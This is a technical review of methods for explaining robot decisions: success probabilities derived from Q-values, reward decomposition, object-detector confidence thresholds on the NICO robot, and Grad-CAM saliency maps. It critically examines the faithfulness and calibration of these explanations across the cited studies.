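A well-trained success table would correctly give 80% for snatching and 100% for clearing. But the robot would then have to report that it chose the option with the lower chance of success, and the operator would reasonably ask why. The table can't supply the reason because it has no influence on the arm's choice. The robot would also have to tell the operator that it gives up some reliability for speed.

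This conflict disappears if the robot chooses by the chance of success. The planner in VINE, a system by Park and colleagues, estimates this chance for each candidate plan and selects the plan with the highest estimate. If it reported that estimate, it would be reporting the number it used to make the choice. The explanation would cover only the choice between subgoals, because a separate policy controls the arm. VINE also builds its tree of possible plans before the arm starts to move, so the estimate doesn't account for anything that goes wrong during the movement.

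The robot could instead report its distance from the goal. The first half of Cruz and colleagues' derivation produces *n*, and "I am about two moves from the table" would be accurate for a robot whose moves always work. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a robot with a value function trained directly on distance. For a successful attempt, the target is minus the number of steps left, and for a failed one it is a large negative number. The resulting value still mixes time with risk. If a failure counted as −1,000, a robot that always needed 110 more steps would have an average value of −110, and a robot that needed 10 steps but failed one time in ten would have almost the same average, −109.

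### Negative Q-values and tasks without an end

The logarithm also causes a practical problem because it is undefined for negative numbers, and many robots have negative Q-values. Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, had this problem with a simulated drone that searches for a mailbox in a 40-by-40-metre square. The drone moves one metre at a time in one of four directions. It receives 100 for finding the mailbox and 1 for getting closer, and it loses 1 for moving away and 0.1 for each step. It also loses 100 if it tries to leave the square or takes more than 150 steps.

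Their solution is to rescale the Q-values before applying the formula:

Q_norm = (Q − Q_min)·(R − b) / (Q_max − Q_min)

Q_max and Q_min are the highest and lowest Q-values observed for any action in the same state, and *b* is a small constant meant to keep the result above zero. As printed, the equation gives 0 for the lowest Q-value. Adding *b* at the end would correct this.

After the rescaling, *R* practically cancels out, so the result depends almost entirely on where a Q-value lies between the lowest and highest values seen in that state. The highest value always gets nearly 100%. For example, near the bottom-right corner, the drone's explanation could be that it moved left because this had a 97% probability of success, against 88% for moving right. These probabilities don't depend on how often the drone finds the mailbox. Working backwards through the formula, they mean that moving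 left was about 87% of the way from the lowest to the highest value, and moving right about 58%.

The main consequence, which Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge, is that a drone that had failed to learn the task could still report high chances of success. They attribute the high percentages in their own results to the simplicity of the task. But the rescaling alone would tend to produce such percentages, since even a value halfway between the extremes becomes 85%.

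They also applied the method to a task that never ends, in which a new mailbox appears whenever the drone finds one. This task has no final reward, so *R* becomes the largest reward the drone can receive in a single step. The percentages looked similar to those from the first task, with 97% for flying forward and 95% for flying left from the same spot. But it is unclear what outcome these percentages describe, because the drone never completes the task and the formula doesn't refer to finding the next mailbox.

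Ayala, Cruz and colleagues introduced this use of the largest single reward in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (2021), where they trained a program to play the video game Space Invaders. At the start of a game, the Q-values of all six actions were between 6.85 and 7.15, and the formula turned them into chances of success between 67.8% and 68.8%. The researchers note that such similar numbers do little to explain why the program did not choose another action.

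The level of the estimated chance of success is just as uncertain. The published range corresponds to an *R* of about 30, the points for a ship in the top row of aliens. An extra ship that sometimes flies past is worth 200 points, and with *R* = 200 the same Q-values would give a chance of about 27%.

Portugal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment*, tried to learn the chance of success with a network instead of a table, in a simulated car race observed through images. They first followed the learning-based method and trained the network on a success signal of 0 or 1 without discounting. After they limited its output to between 0 and 1, the estimate stayed at 0.6 throughout training.

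They then trained the network on the discounted race reward and kept the limit on its output. Its estimate rose to about 75% during training, but a network trained this way is a second Q-network with a restricted range. The formula, with a different rescaling, gave 62% for the same task. The researchers consider the network's estimate better, but they don't compare either number with how often the car completed the track.

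### What 183 people thought of the percentages

People who know nothing about machine learning clearly prefer percentages to Q-values, whether or not the percentages are right. Cruz, Young and colleagues recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded the roughly 20% who finished in less than five minutes, leaving 183.

Every participant saw the same four scenarios in the same order: a robot crossing a small island divided into squares, the simulated room task, the sorting arm, and videos of the real Nao robot walking to a table. Each scenario contained two actions. For one, someone asked the robot why it took that action. For the other, someone asked why it did not do something else, and the robot answered with a counterfactual explanation, which compares the two options.

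For each of the eight answers, chance decided whether the participant read a version with Q-values or one with percentages. On the island, for example, the robot had moved east "because it has a Q-value of -0.411" or because of a 65.6% probability of reaching the goal. Participants then rated the usefulness of the explanation from 0 to 10. The table shows the mean ratings, with standard deviations in brackets, for people who rated their own expertise in machine learning as 0 to 2 out of 10 and for those who rated it as 8 to 10:

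| Explanation | 84 non-experts | 22 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values, all answers | 1.94 (2.49) | 7.33 (2.06) |
| Percentages, all answers | 7.56 (2.80) | 8.36 (1.18) |
| Q-values, "why?" | 1.38 (2.15) | 7.41 (2.06) |
| Q-values, "why not?" | 2.50 (2.68) | 7.26 (2.08) |
| Percentages, "why?" | 7.25 (2.93) | 8.58 (1.16) |
| Percentages, "why not?" | 7.88 (2.63) | 8.15 (1.17) |

Non-experts rated the percentages 5.6 points higher than the Q-values, a gap of about twice the standard deviation. The paper's significance tests compare each set of ratings only with the midpoint of 5, not with each other, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper also states that non-experts' ratings varied less for percentages. The plotted ratings for the group as a whole are closer together for percentages, but among non-experts the standard deviation was slightly larger for percentages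 than for Q-values.

The result for counterfactual answers is weaker. Non-experts rated percentages 7.88 when the robot compared two actions and 7.25 when it justified one, while experts rated them slightly higher when it justified one. The researchers didn't test these differences. The two types of answer also involved different actions and numbers. In the room task, the counterfactual answer compared a 0% chance with a 100% chance, while the simple answer cited 89.7%. People may have preferred the counterfactual answer because its numbers were clearer, not because it made a comparison.

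A Q-value without any explanation of its scale is also a weak baseline. The survey didn't test an explanation such as "I went right because that is the shortest way to the table", so it can't show that percentages are the best choice for non-experts.

The participants rated sentences about pictures and videos and never worked with a robot, so usefulness may not have been their main concern, as Cruz, Young and colleagues point out. They did not measure trust or test whether participants could predict the robot's next move or notice a wrong explanation. The ratings show how plausible and readable the sentences seemed, and a made-up percentage might have scored just as well.

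Some of the numbers in the survey were inconsistent. It gave 95.8% for the Nao robot, where the formula gives 93.6%. For the island, where the percentages came from counting, the survey paper gives a Q-value of 0.181 for the move with a 73.6% chance of success. *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, 2023) gives this Q-value as −0.181, and the formula could not have produced a percentage from that negative value. Participants had no way to notice either problem.

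## Can a Q-value be split into reasons?

An operator can see from a percentage how good an action looks, but not what is good about it. Many rewards are sums of several parts, such as one for picking up the right object and another for avoiding collisions. In reward decomposition, the robot learns a separate Q-value for each part and can then report which parts favoured its choice. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), van Seijen and colleagues split Q-values in 2017 to make learning more efficient. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) then proposed using the parts as explanations.

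### Adding up the parts

If r_c is the reward for part *c*, the total reward is r = Σ r_c. Discounting and averaging don't disturb this sum, so the Q-values add up in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The robot takes the action with the highest total. To explain why it preferred action *a* to action *b*, software subtracts the values part by part:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b)

A positive difference favours *a*, and a negative one favours *b*. The differences add up to the gap between the two totals.

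Suppose that an arm should pick up cubes rather than bowls, and purple objects before blue ones. It picks up a blue cube and leaves a purple bowl. The values below are invented:

| Part of the reward | Blue cube | Purple bowl | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right shape | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.40 |
| Firm grip | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Short movement | −0.05 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| No collisions | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
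| Right colour order | 0.35 | 0.80 | −0.45 |
| Total | 1.30 | 1.15 | +0.15 |

Five differences are a lot to take in, and some rewards have more than ten parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. The blue cube's disadvantages add up to 0.50. Shape alone contributes 0.40, which isn't enough, but shape and grip together contribute 0.60, so the explanation can leave out the short movement.

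The explanation also includes the disadvantages that make these advantages necessary. Without the grip, only the 0.40 for shape would remain, and the colour disadvantage of 0.45 outweighs it. The robot could therefore say, "I took the blue cube because it has the right shape and I can grip it firmly, although the bowl ranks higher on colour."

### Learning the parts together

The parts make sense as forecasts only if they all refer to the same future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues update each part with

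Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α·[ r_c + γ·Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a) ]

where *a⁺* is the action with the highest total in the next state. The 2017 method instead used whichever next action was best for the part in question, so each part had its own idea of what the robot would do next.

In a simulated grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, an agent trained with the older method got stuck in the cell directly below the treasure. The correct move was up, which ends the attempt, but the agent kept moving right into the wall until the attempt ran out. Training had computed the gold value as if the agent would go for the gold next, and the treasure value as if it would go for the treasure. Both remained possible after the agent hit the wall, so the sum for moving right was higher than the value of taking the treasure.

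Juozapaitis and colleagues found this out from the bar chart of the Q-value's parts, which showed extra predicted gold for every move except up. The agent never collected that gold, so the chart was wrong as a forecast. But it explained the decision faithfully, because the predicted gold changed which move had the highest total.

The researchers proved that using the shared next action leads to the correct value for every part when values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but simple networks trained this way came very close to the correct values on the small grid.

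### Picking up cubes in colour order

*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies reward decomposition to grasping. A simulated arm with a suction cup faces seven or more cubes and bowls in random colours. It should pick up the cubes in rainbow order, starting from the purple end. The shape reward is 1 for a cube and 0 for a bowl. The colour reward rises from 0 for red to 1 for purple in steps of 0.2.

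Three depth cameras supply a height map of 320 by 160 pixels. Two separate networks each use it to compute a value map with one Q-value per pixel, one map for shape and the other for colour. Software adds the maps pixel by pixel, and the arm performs a built-in pick-up movement at the pixel with the highest total.

In the second task, a simulated aircraft looks for a landing spot among coloured blocks. It receives a reward of 1 for a surface tilted by no more than 5 degrees and another 1 if the surface is also not grey.

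Lu and colleagues compared this design with ordinary Q-learning, in which a single map learns the summed reward. For grasping, the robot chose a pixel that earned the highest available reward 90.93% of the time with separate maps and 87.64% with a single map. For landing, both methods chose correctly in nine of ten runs (90%), each with a single landing. The grasping gap is smaller than the variation between runs, if the reported spreads of 0.066 and 0.059 are fractions rather than percentages. Splitting the reward did not visibly worsen the robot's choices, but these tests are too small to show that it improves them.

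The explanation starts with a bar chart of three candidates: the chosen pixel, the pixel with the highest colour value and the pixel with the highest shape value. A second chart shows the differences between each pair. In one scene, the arm chose a blue cube, although a purple bowl had the highest colour value and a green cube had the highest shape value. The charts show that the bowl lost because of its shape and the green cube because of its colour.

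Templates turn the charts into sentences. For "why this object?", the template names the part with the highest value. For "why not that one?", it names the parts on which the chosen object did better. Lu and colleagues also gave the numbers to ChatGPT, together with a description of the task. One scene had these values:

| Candidate | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen pixel, on a blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
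| Pixel A, on a blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| Pixel B, on a red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

When ChatGPT was asked why the arm preferred the chosen pixel to the red cube, it answered that the pixel's higher colour value outweighed the cube's higher shape value. This matches the numbers, but a few sample answers can't show that a language model's answers will always be faithful to its input. The researchers don't report testing the charts or sentences with people.

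The same scene shows a weakness in the template for "why?". The template would name colour, because 0.557 is higher than 0.516. But the chosen pixel is 0.02 worse on colour and 0.09 better on shape than its closest rival, pixel A, so colour counted against the choice. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem that a part can add a large amount to every action's value and still have little effect on which action wins. An explanation should therefore give the differences between actions on each part, rather than name the part with the largest value.

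### Why the bars are faithful to the choice

The robot chooses a pixel by adding up the numbers shown in the bars, so unlike the learned success table described earlier, these numbers influence the arm. If the blue cube's total is higher than the red cube's, the differences between their bars add up to the whole gap.

This also makes the explanation easy to test. If colour was the reason for leaving the red cube, removing the colour map should change the outcome. It does among the three candidates, where the red cube scores highest on shape alone, with 0.745 against 0.516 and 0.426.

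The argument holds only when the robot takes the action with the highest total, so it fails for random moves during training. It also doesn't show whether the values are accurate. Lu and colleagues consider their explanations reliable to a certain extent because the robot performs well, but performance depends only on the totals. If the shape value of the red cube were 0.2 too high and its colour value 0.2 too low, the arm would behave the same, but the operator would see two wrong bars.

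Some errors are easier to spot in the parts of a Q-value than in the total. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained a simulated moon lander with the older method and found large positive values for a speed penalty, which can only be negative. They traced this to an interaction between the training software and small early errors. MacGlashan and colleagues saw predicted crash penalties rise above zero in the same simulation, and fixed this by forcing the value to stay negative.

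### The designer chooses the reasons

An explanation can include only the parts of the reward that the designers have named. *QT-Opt* has two such parts, success and the step penalty. Separating them would show the operator how much the penalty had lowered a Q-value, but not how much discounting had lowered it.

The gripper reward of Unni Krishnan and colleagues has more parts. An operator could understand the part for lifting the object, but citing the part for similarity to another network's grasp would leave the operator asking why that network proposed it.

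A faithful explanation may also consist mostly of shaping rewards, which are added to help training. For the moon lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping rewards for low speed and closeness to the landing pad governed nearly all decisions, even near the ground, where the researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most. An engineer would want to know this, but an operator who asked about safety might find the answer strange.

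Rewards with named parts can also add up to a total that doesn't express the task. If the colour reward in Lu and colleagues' design applies to any object the arm picks up, a red cube earns 0 for colour and 1 for shape, while a purple bowl earns 1 for colour and 0 for shape. Both total 1, although the arm is supposed to collect only cubes. The bars would show that colour and shape cancelled out, but not that the designers had weighted them badly.

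Researchers have tried to find the parts automatically. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier methods either required prior knowledge of the environment or reduced performance. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites the reward's program code so that it returns named parts. A simulation then plays out the future and adds up the reward for each part, without retraining the controller. The researchers tested this on a simulated system of four water tanks. The totals, shown as bars, are the simulation's predictions, which may differ from the values that shaped the controller's decisions.

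### What the bars leave unexplained

Each bar is itself the output of a network. In the scene with two pixels on blue cubes, the template would give "due to its shape" as the reason the arm preferred one pixel to the other, which is confusing because both are on cubes. The shape value probably measures more than shape.

After taking the red cube, the arm could still pick up a blue one, which is worth 0.8 for colour. Yet the red cube's colour value is only 0.017, so later grasps seem to add very little to the value. If so, the shape value of 0.516 is roughly the estimated chance of lifting a cube at that pixel, and "grip" might be a better label than "shape". The colour value of 0.557 implies a different chance of lifting something blue, about 70% (0.557 / 0.8). The shape network may give some chance that the object isn't a cube, or the two networks may estimate different chances of a successful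 grip, but the bars don't show which.

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tries to explain each part of the reward by learning which factors in the robot's observations lie behind it. Without such a method, the operator learns that a pixel scored badly for shape, but not whether the cause was a shadow, another object or a mistake in the network.

### Continuous movements and real arms

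Comparing two actions requires a list of actions to choose from. Lu and colleagues have one because their robot arm chooses among 51,200 pixels and its pick-up movement is fixed. The bars can't explain the arm's path or the suction cup's angle. Many robots instead choose continuous movements. They often use an actor network, which outputs the movement, and a critic network, which estimates Q-values and is used to train the actor.

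MacGlashan and colleagues split the critic for such systems and measure the influence of each part. They compare the direction in which a small change to the movement would raise the total with the direction when one part is missing. If all parts have equal weight, this simplifies to

influence of part c = λ·‖∇ₐ Q_c(s, a)‖

where λ is a constant and the rest is how steeply the part's value changes with the movement. A part that is large but equal for all movements has an influence of zero. For a simulated two-legged robot, forward progress had the most influence until the robot was about to fall into a pit, when the penalty for falling took over. The measure gives strength but not direction, so a part that favours a movement and a part that opposes it can have the same influence.

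Researchers have split critics to speed up learning on real robot arms. *SLAC* (2025) does this for robots that must, for example, drive somewhere without colliding while holding an object upright. Each part of its critic depends only on the components of the movement that affect it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training*, use one part for the task and another for the grasp. In 20 test attempts per task, their arms placed a tennis ball correctly 80% of the time and a banana 90%, compared with 60% for each with an earlier method. They also changed how the gripper learns, so the split may not account for all of the improvement.

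Explanations drawn from these critics would need care, because Li and colleagues use theirs only in training. This may have made an actor more likely to choose a movement, but the actor doesn't use the critic's values when choosing, and its movement needn't have the highest total.

The grasp part would also say little about the grasp. Its reward at each step is γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), plus a penalty for switching the gripper, where Φ is a number between 0 and 1 based on the gripper's force or width. When these rewards are discounted and added up over *T* steps, all the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving

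γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s)

plus the switching penalties. The term Φ(s) is the same for every action the arm could take now. With γ at 0.97, the other term is below 0.05 if the attempt lasts another 100 steps. In a long attempt, a bar labelled "grasp" would therefore mostly compare how often the gripper is expected to open and close, even though this reward was designed to teach the robot to hold on to things.

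## What can detected objects and confidence thresholds explain?

An operator who asks why a robot left a mug on the table first needs to know whether the robot found the mug, and may not need a breakdown of a Q-value. If the robot has a separate object detector, software can use the detector's boxes, names and confidences to tell the operator whether it found the mug. Kerzel and colleagues built explanations of this kind for NICO, including the one about the lemon and the peach. They don't show why the detector assigned those confidences, and they omit any object it missed.

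### How NICO turns a picture into sentences

NICO's detector is RetinaNet, a network that covers the image with a dense grid of overlapping candidate boxes. A 640 by 480 pixel image has 163,206 of them, according to *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022). For each candidate, one part of the network computes a confidence for every object name it can assign, and another part adjusts the edges of the box.

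To avoid labelling photographs by hand, Kerzel and colleagues trained the detector on 350 synthetic images of 18 everyday objects. On 35 other synthetic images containing 105 objects, it found nearly all of the objects. About 95% of its detections were correct, and the rest were duplicates. On photographs of real objects, it also confused some objects with others and missed some.

Two rules clean up the output:

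- **Two thresholds.** The software discards any detection with a confidence below 0.5. It draws a green box around detections that reach 0.7 and a red box around those in between.
- **Overlap.** If two boxes overlap by more than 85%, the software keeps only the one with the higher confidence.

The overlap is the area that two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 8 pixels, share 9,200 of 10,800 pixels, or 85.2%. With a shift of 9 pixels, the overlap would be 83.5% and both boxes would stay. The rule therefore mainly applies when the detector has given one object two names. A small mug in a large bowl would normally keep its own box.

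Templates then turn the remaining detections into sentences. For objects in green boxes, the robot says that it found the object "with high confidence". For objects in red boxes, such as a red mug with a confidence score of 0.56, the template adds "perhaps" and "low confidence".

### The mug that lost to a bowl

For one photograph, the robot reported a bowl (0.93), a ball (0.92) and an orange (0.90) with high confidence, and "perhaps" a banana (0.50). The detector had also produced two overlapping boxes, labelled "mug" (0.68) and "bowl" (0.69). The robot explained that perhaps it had found a mug, "but it was on top of a bowl which had slightly higher confidence", so perhaps it had found a bowl.

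An operator who knows the two rules can work out what would have changed this result. If the mug had scored 0.71, the robot would have selected it and reported it without the "perhaps". With a single threshold of 0.7, the robot would have reported neither object. Anyone can check these predictions against the code, so the explanation is faithful to the filtering.

The explanation is easy to misread. "On top of a bowl" suggests a mug stacked on a bowl, but the detector had probably given one object two names. The explanation also doesn't include a reason for the 0.01 difference that decided the outcome. If the handle was facing away from the camera, turning the object might have helped, but the operator would have to guess this.

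The discarded name can still be useful. Kerzel and colleagues suggest that if someone asks for a lemon and NICO recognises only a peach, the robot could investigate further, because its software still has "lemon" as the second choice.

### How often the sentences were right

The researchers tested the detector on 20 real photographs containing 119 objects. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that the detector found and named correctly:

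| Threshold | Overlap rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 74% | 63% |
| 0.7 | No | 88% | 59% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 79% | 56% |
| 0.7 | Yes | 89% | 53% |

These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives a higher precision without the overlap rule, 77% and 92%, with the same recall. According to the text, the overlap rule slightly lowers both precision and recall, but in the table precision goes up.

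Based on the table's percentages, the overlap rule removed roughly 16 or 17 boxes at the 0.5 threshold, and about 8 of them had the right name. At 0.7, it removed about 9 boxes, of which about 7 had the right name. Kerzel and colleagues explain that double detections often include both the right name and a wrong one. In this test, the wrong name often had the higher confidence, so an operator who hears that a "mug" box was removed in favor of a "bowl" box shouldn't assume that the object is a bowl.

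### What "perhaps" is worth

The same counts show how reliable the red boxes were. With the overlap rule, about 85 boxes remained at the 0.5 threshold and 71 at the 0.7 threshold, so about 14 were red, with a confidence between the two. Only 4 of these were correct, while a well-calibrated detector would have had between 7 and 10 correct. Of the 71 green boxes, 63 were correct.

The "perhaps" is therefore a useful warning, but at a confidence of 0.56 the chance of being correct was closer to 30% than 56%. Fourteen boxes are too few for a precise estimate, but the result was no better without the overlap rule, when about 5 of 21 were correct. The higher precision figures in the running text lead to nearly the same counts.

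This is the opposite of RetinaNet's usual error. *From Black-box to White-box* (2021) found that its confidences tend to be too low. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) links this to the focal loss, a training objective that gives more weight to difficult examples. That work used a RetinaNet trained on a large collection of photographs, while NICO's detector was trained on synthetic images. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), detectors often become poorly calibrated on images unlike those they were trained on. Confidences can then be too high or too low, and the error can differ between types and sizes of object, so an operator can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

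Engineers can recalibrate a detector after training. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) cites evidence that simple methods work well, but cautions that better calibration does not by itself guarantee a particular rate of missed objects. The usual methods also need labelled examples from the setting where the detector will work. For NICO, this would mean labelling photographs of its own table, which the synthetic images were meant to make unnecessary.

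A single threshold can also treat objects unequally. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) finds that detectors that search for any object named in a text assign too little confidence to small objects. A correction reduced the average gap between confidence and precision for small objects from 0.102 to 0.047. If NICO's detector had the same bias, a spoon would get a "perhaps" more often than a bowl that the detector located equally well.

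Calibration also depends on how closely a box must match the true one to count as correct. In *Beyond Classification* (2023), two other detectors, Faster R-CNN and FCOS, had similar calibration errors on one dataset when the required overlap was 50%. At 75%, FCOS was much better calibrated. A confidence of 0.8 might therefore be about right for a mug's rough location but too high for the exact position of its edges, which matters more for grasping.

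### Objects that get no sentence

The 119 objects in the photographs had only about 85 boxes, so at least 34 objects had none. The templates work through the list of boxes, so the robot would not have mentioned these objects. It also could not have given a low confidence for them, because missed objects have no confidence attached (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that detectors don't estimate the probability that a region is empty. If NICO doesn't mention the left side of the table, the operator can't conclude that nothing is there.

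Miller and colleagues identify five ways in which a detector can lose an object. Applied to NICO's templates, they would have the following results:

| What goes wrong in the detector | What the operator would hear |
|---|---|
| No candidate box covers the object | Nothing |
| The network shifts a good box off the object | Nothing, or a report of a badly placed box |
| No name reaches the threshold | Nothing |
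| Only a wrong name reaches the threshold | The wrong name |
| A badly placed box has a higher confidence than a well-placed one and replaces it | A report of the badly placed box |

The first failure is unlikely in RetinaNet because it has so many candidate boxes. The others are hard to tell apart by their output. Miller and colleagues found that badly placed boxes mostly result from errors in the part of the network that names objects, not the part that positions boxes, so an engineer looking only at the output would probably suspect the wrong part.

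Their method can identify the failure, but it requires the missed object's identity and location. A robot at work doesn't have this information, although an operator could supply roughly that by pointing at the mug and naming it.

### Starting from the operator's question

A robot can mention a missed object if its software starts from what the operator asked for and not from the list of boxes. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, do this for a wheelchair-mounted arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. A user might ask why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup". A language model extracts the object and the action from the question and compares them with the robot's records in four steps:

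1. Is the object in the database of things the robot knows? If not, the robot explains that it doesn't know this object. This happened with a toy pineapple.
2. Is the action available right now? If so, the robot answers that it can do it after all.
3. Is the object on the list of things the robot currently detects? If not, the robot explains that it knows green mugs but can't find one here.
4. Is the action blocked because something else has to happen first? If so, the robot names the missing condition. If not, it explains that it has not learned this action.

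If the user objects to the answer, the same model, which can also process images, looks for the object in the camera picture and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If this fails, the user steers the gripper to the object so that the robot can record its position. NICO's sentences give the operator no such way to correct the robot.

Besch and colleagues tested 13 cases of undetected objects three times each, and every explanation was correct. For 11 cases with a missing condition, accuracy was 79%. Many of the errors came from the robot's internal names. For example, the kitchen cabinet was called "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as a bag. A dictionary of unusual names raised accuracy to 92%. In an earlier trial, a green apple led the language model to conclude that the "greenish mug" was present. One of the researchers and a language model judged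 the answers, and there was no study with users.

A screen can show operators which objects the robot missed without their having to ask. *A Multi-Modal Interaction Framework for Efficient Human-Robot Collaborative Shelf Picking* (2025) describes a system that draws detections on live video, next to a chat window showing a language model's reasoning. An operator who sees a carton without an outline can tell that the detector missed it. The omission would be harder to notice in a spoken list.

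None of these systems explains why the detector missed the object. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, show that the camera image often reveals the reason. They made a simulated arm fail to find objects for one of four known reasons: something covered the object, it was absent, the instruction used an unfamiliar name, or the light was dim. A classifier trained on the camera images identified the correct reason in 91% of cases, compared with just under a third for always guessing the most common one.

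Six general vision-language models did much worse with the same kind of images. None named the right reason in more than a fifth of cases, and the best model reached only 42% when the researchers removed the option to decline. When the models received the relevant fact as a sentence, they chose the right reason at least 90% of the time, so their difficulty was in detecting the fact in the image rather than reasoning from it.

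A small trained classifier could add "something is covering the mug" to "I can't find the mug". This would tell the operator what to change, although it would describe the scene rather than the detector's computation. People might also ask many questions unrelated to detection. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) lists seven topics that people might ask a kitchen robot about. Some concern detection, such as an apple mistaken for a pear or a lemon the robot didn't see. Others include objects out of reach, failed grasps and misunderstood speech.

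### Explanations that need a separate detector

All of these explanations rely on a detector whose output guides the arm. An end-to-end network has no such detector, and Kerzel and colleagues point out that its training data also lack the labelled boxes needed to train one.

Engineers could train an object detector on separate data and run it alongside an end-to-end policy. The robot could then report a mug with 0.93 confidence, but the policy would not use that detection to move the arm. If the arm reached past the mug, the detection would not explain why.

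### Reasons with a guaranteed minimum confidence

NICO's sentences give a confidence but no reason for it. A reason, in turn, can fail to show how confident the robot is, because the same reason may fit confident and uncertain decisions equally well. Suppose a robot is 98% confident that an object is a mug and gives its handle as the reason. If the robot would call anything with a handle a mug, the reason is sufficient, but the robot might be only 51% confident about some of those objects.

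Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) measure this weakness in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*. They start from abductive explanations. Each is a set of input values that guarantees the model's answer whatever the other inputs are, and removing any value from the set would lose the guarantee. In their setting, a model computes a score *S* and chooses class +1 if *S* is zero or higher and class −1 otherwise. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a confidence in class +1.

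The Minimum Confidence Threshold, or MCT, of an explanation *E* is the score closest to zero among all inputs *x′* that match the explanation:

MCT(E) = min S(x′) for class +1, or max S(x′) for class −1

Despite its name, it is not a cut-off like NICO's 0.5. It is the worst case that the explanation allows.

Their simplest example classifies iris flowers with two small decision trees, whose outputs are added to give a score. A negative score means Setosa. The explanation "petal width is 1.9" fixes the output of one tree at −2, but the other can still give −3 or −1, depending on petal length. The total is then −5 or −3, and the MCT is −3. This score corresponds to 4.74% confidence that the flower is another species, so the explanation guarantees at least 95.26% confidence in Setosa.

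The method can also search for explanations with a stronger guarantee. It starts with all the input values and tries removing them one at a time. After each removal, a solver computes the worst possible score, and the value stays out only if that score still meets the required minimum.

In a dataset with details of people's work, education and finances, the model was 98% confident in its prediction for one person. An ordinary abductive explanation with five values guaranteed only 51% confidence. An explanation with six values, which did not include all of the first five, guaranteed 89%.

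Chagas and colleagues tested the method on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. The data were tables with 10 to 57 columns and two possible answers. The researchers expect the method to work for other models that provide confidence scores, but they did not test it on an object detector or a robot. For a detector like NICO's, the input values would be pixels. The solver would have to consider every picture that shares the fixed pixels, including pictures that no camera could take, and an explanation made of pixels would mean little to an operator.

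The method might suit a small tree model that uses a few measurements, such as how much of the mug is visible and how bright the scene is, to decide whether to attempt a grasp. The robot could then tell the operator that with 60% of the mug visible in this light, its confidence is at least 0.6, whatever else is on the table. This would guarantee the model's confidence but not its accuracy. If the model were as overconfident as NICO's detector was between 0.5 and 0.7, decisions with a guaranteed confidence of 0.6 could still be wrong more often than right.

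## Can features inside the network supply the reasons?

If a network contains reasons for the confidences and Q-values it outputs, they lie in the layers between the image and the output. Researchers have tried to extract these reasons in three ways. In a small network trained on labelled examples, they marked the parts of an image that influenced an output. In a grasp network for tools, they matched internal features to the tools the robot handles. In vision-language-action models, they split the internal numbers into features that people can name.

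### How Grad-CAM marks parts of a picture

Kerzel and colleagues drew their saliency map of NICO's joint network with Grad-CAM. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed the method for networks with convolutional layers. Such a layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter *k* produces a feature map Aᵏ, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern, such as a red edge, appears. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

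1. Choose one output *y*, such as the score for "mug" or the position of one joint.
2. For every position *(i, j)* in every feature map of the last convolutional layer, compute the gradient ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ. This is the rate at which *y* changes if that number rises slightly.
3. Average the gradients over the *Z* positions of each map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z)·Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results, and replace negative values with 0: L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ·Aᵏ )

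The result *L* is the saliency map, which software stretches to fit the picture. The map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 positions in two image classifiers that the researchers used.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want the regions that raise the score for one class, and regions that lower it probably show something else. Dropping negative values makes less sense for a joint, because a region that lowers the joint value moves the arm just as much as one that raises it. Kerzel and colleagues don't mention changing this step, so their map may show only the regions that push the joint in one direction.

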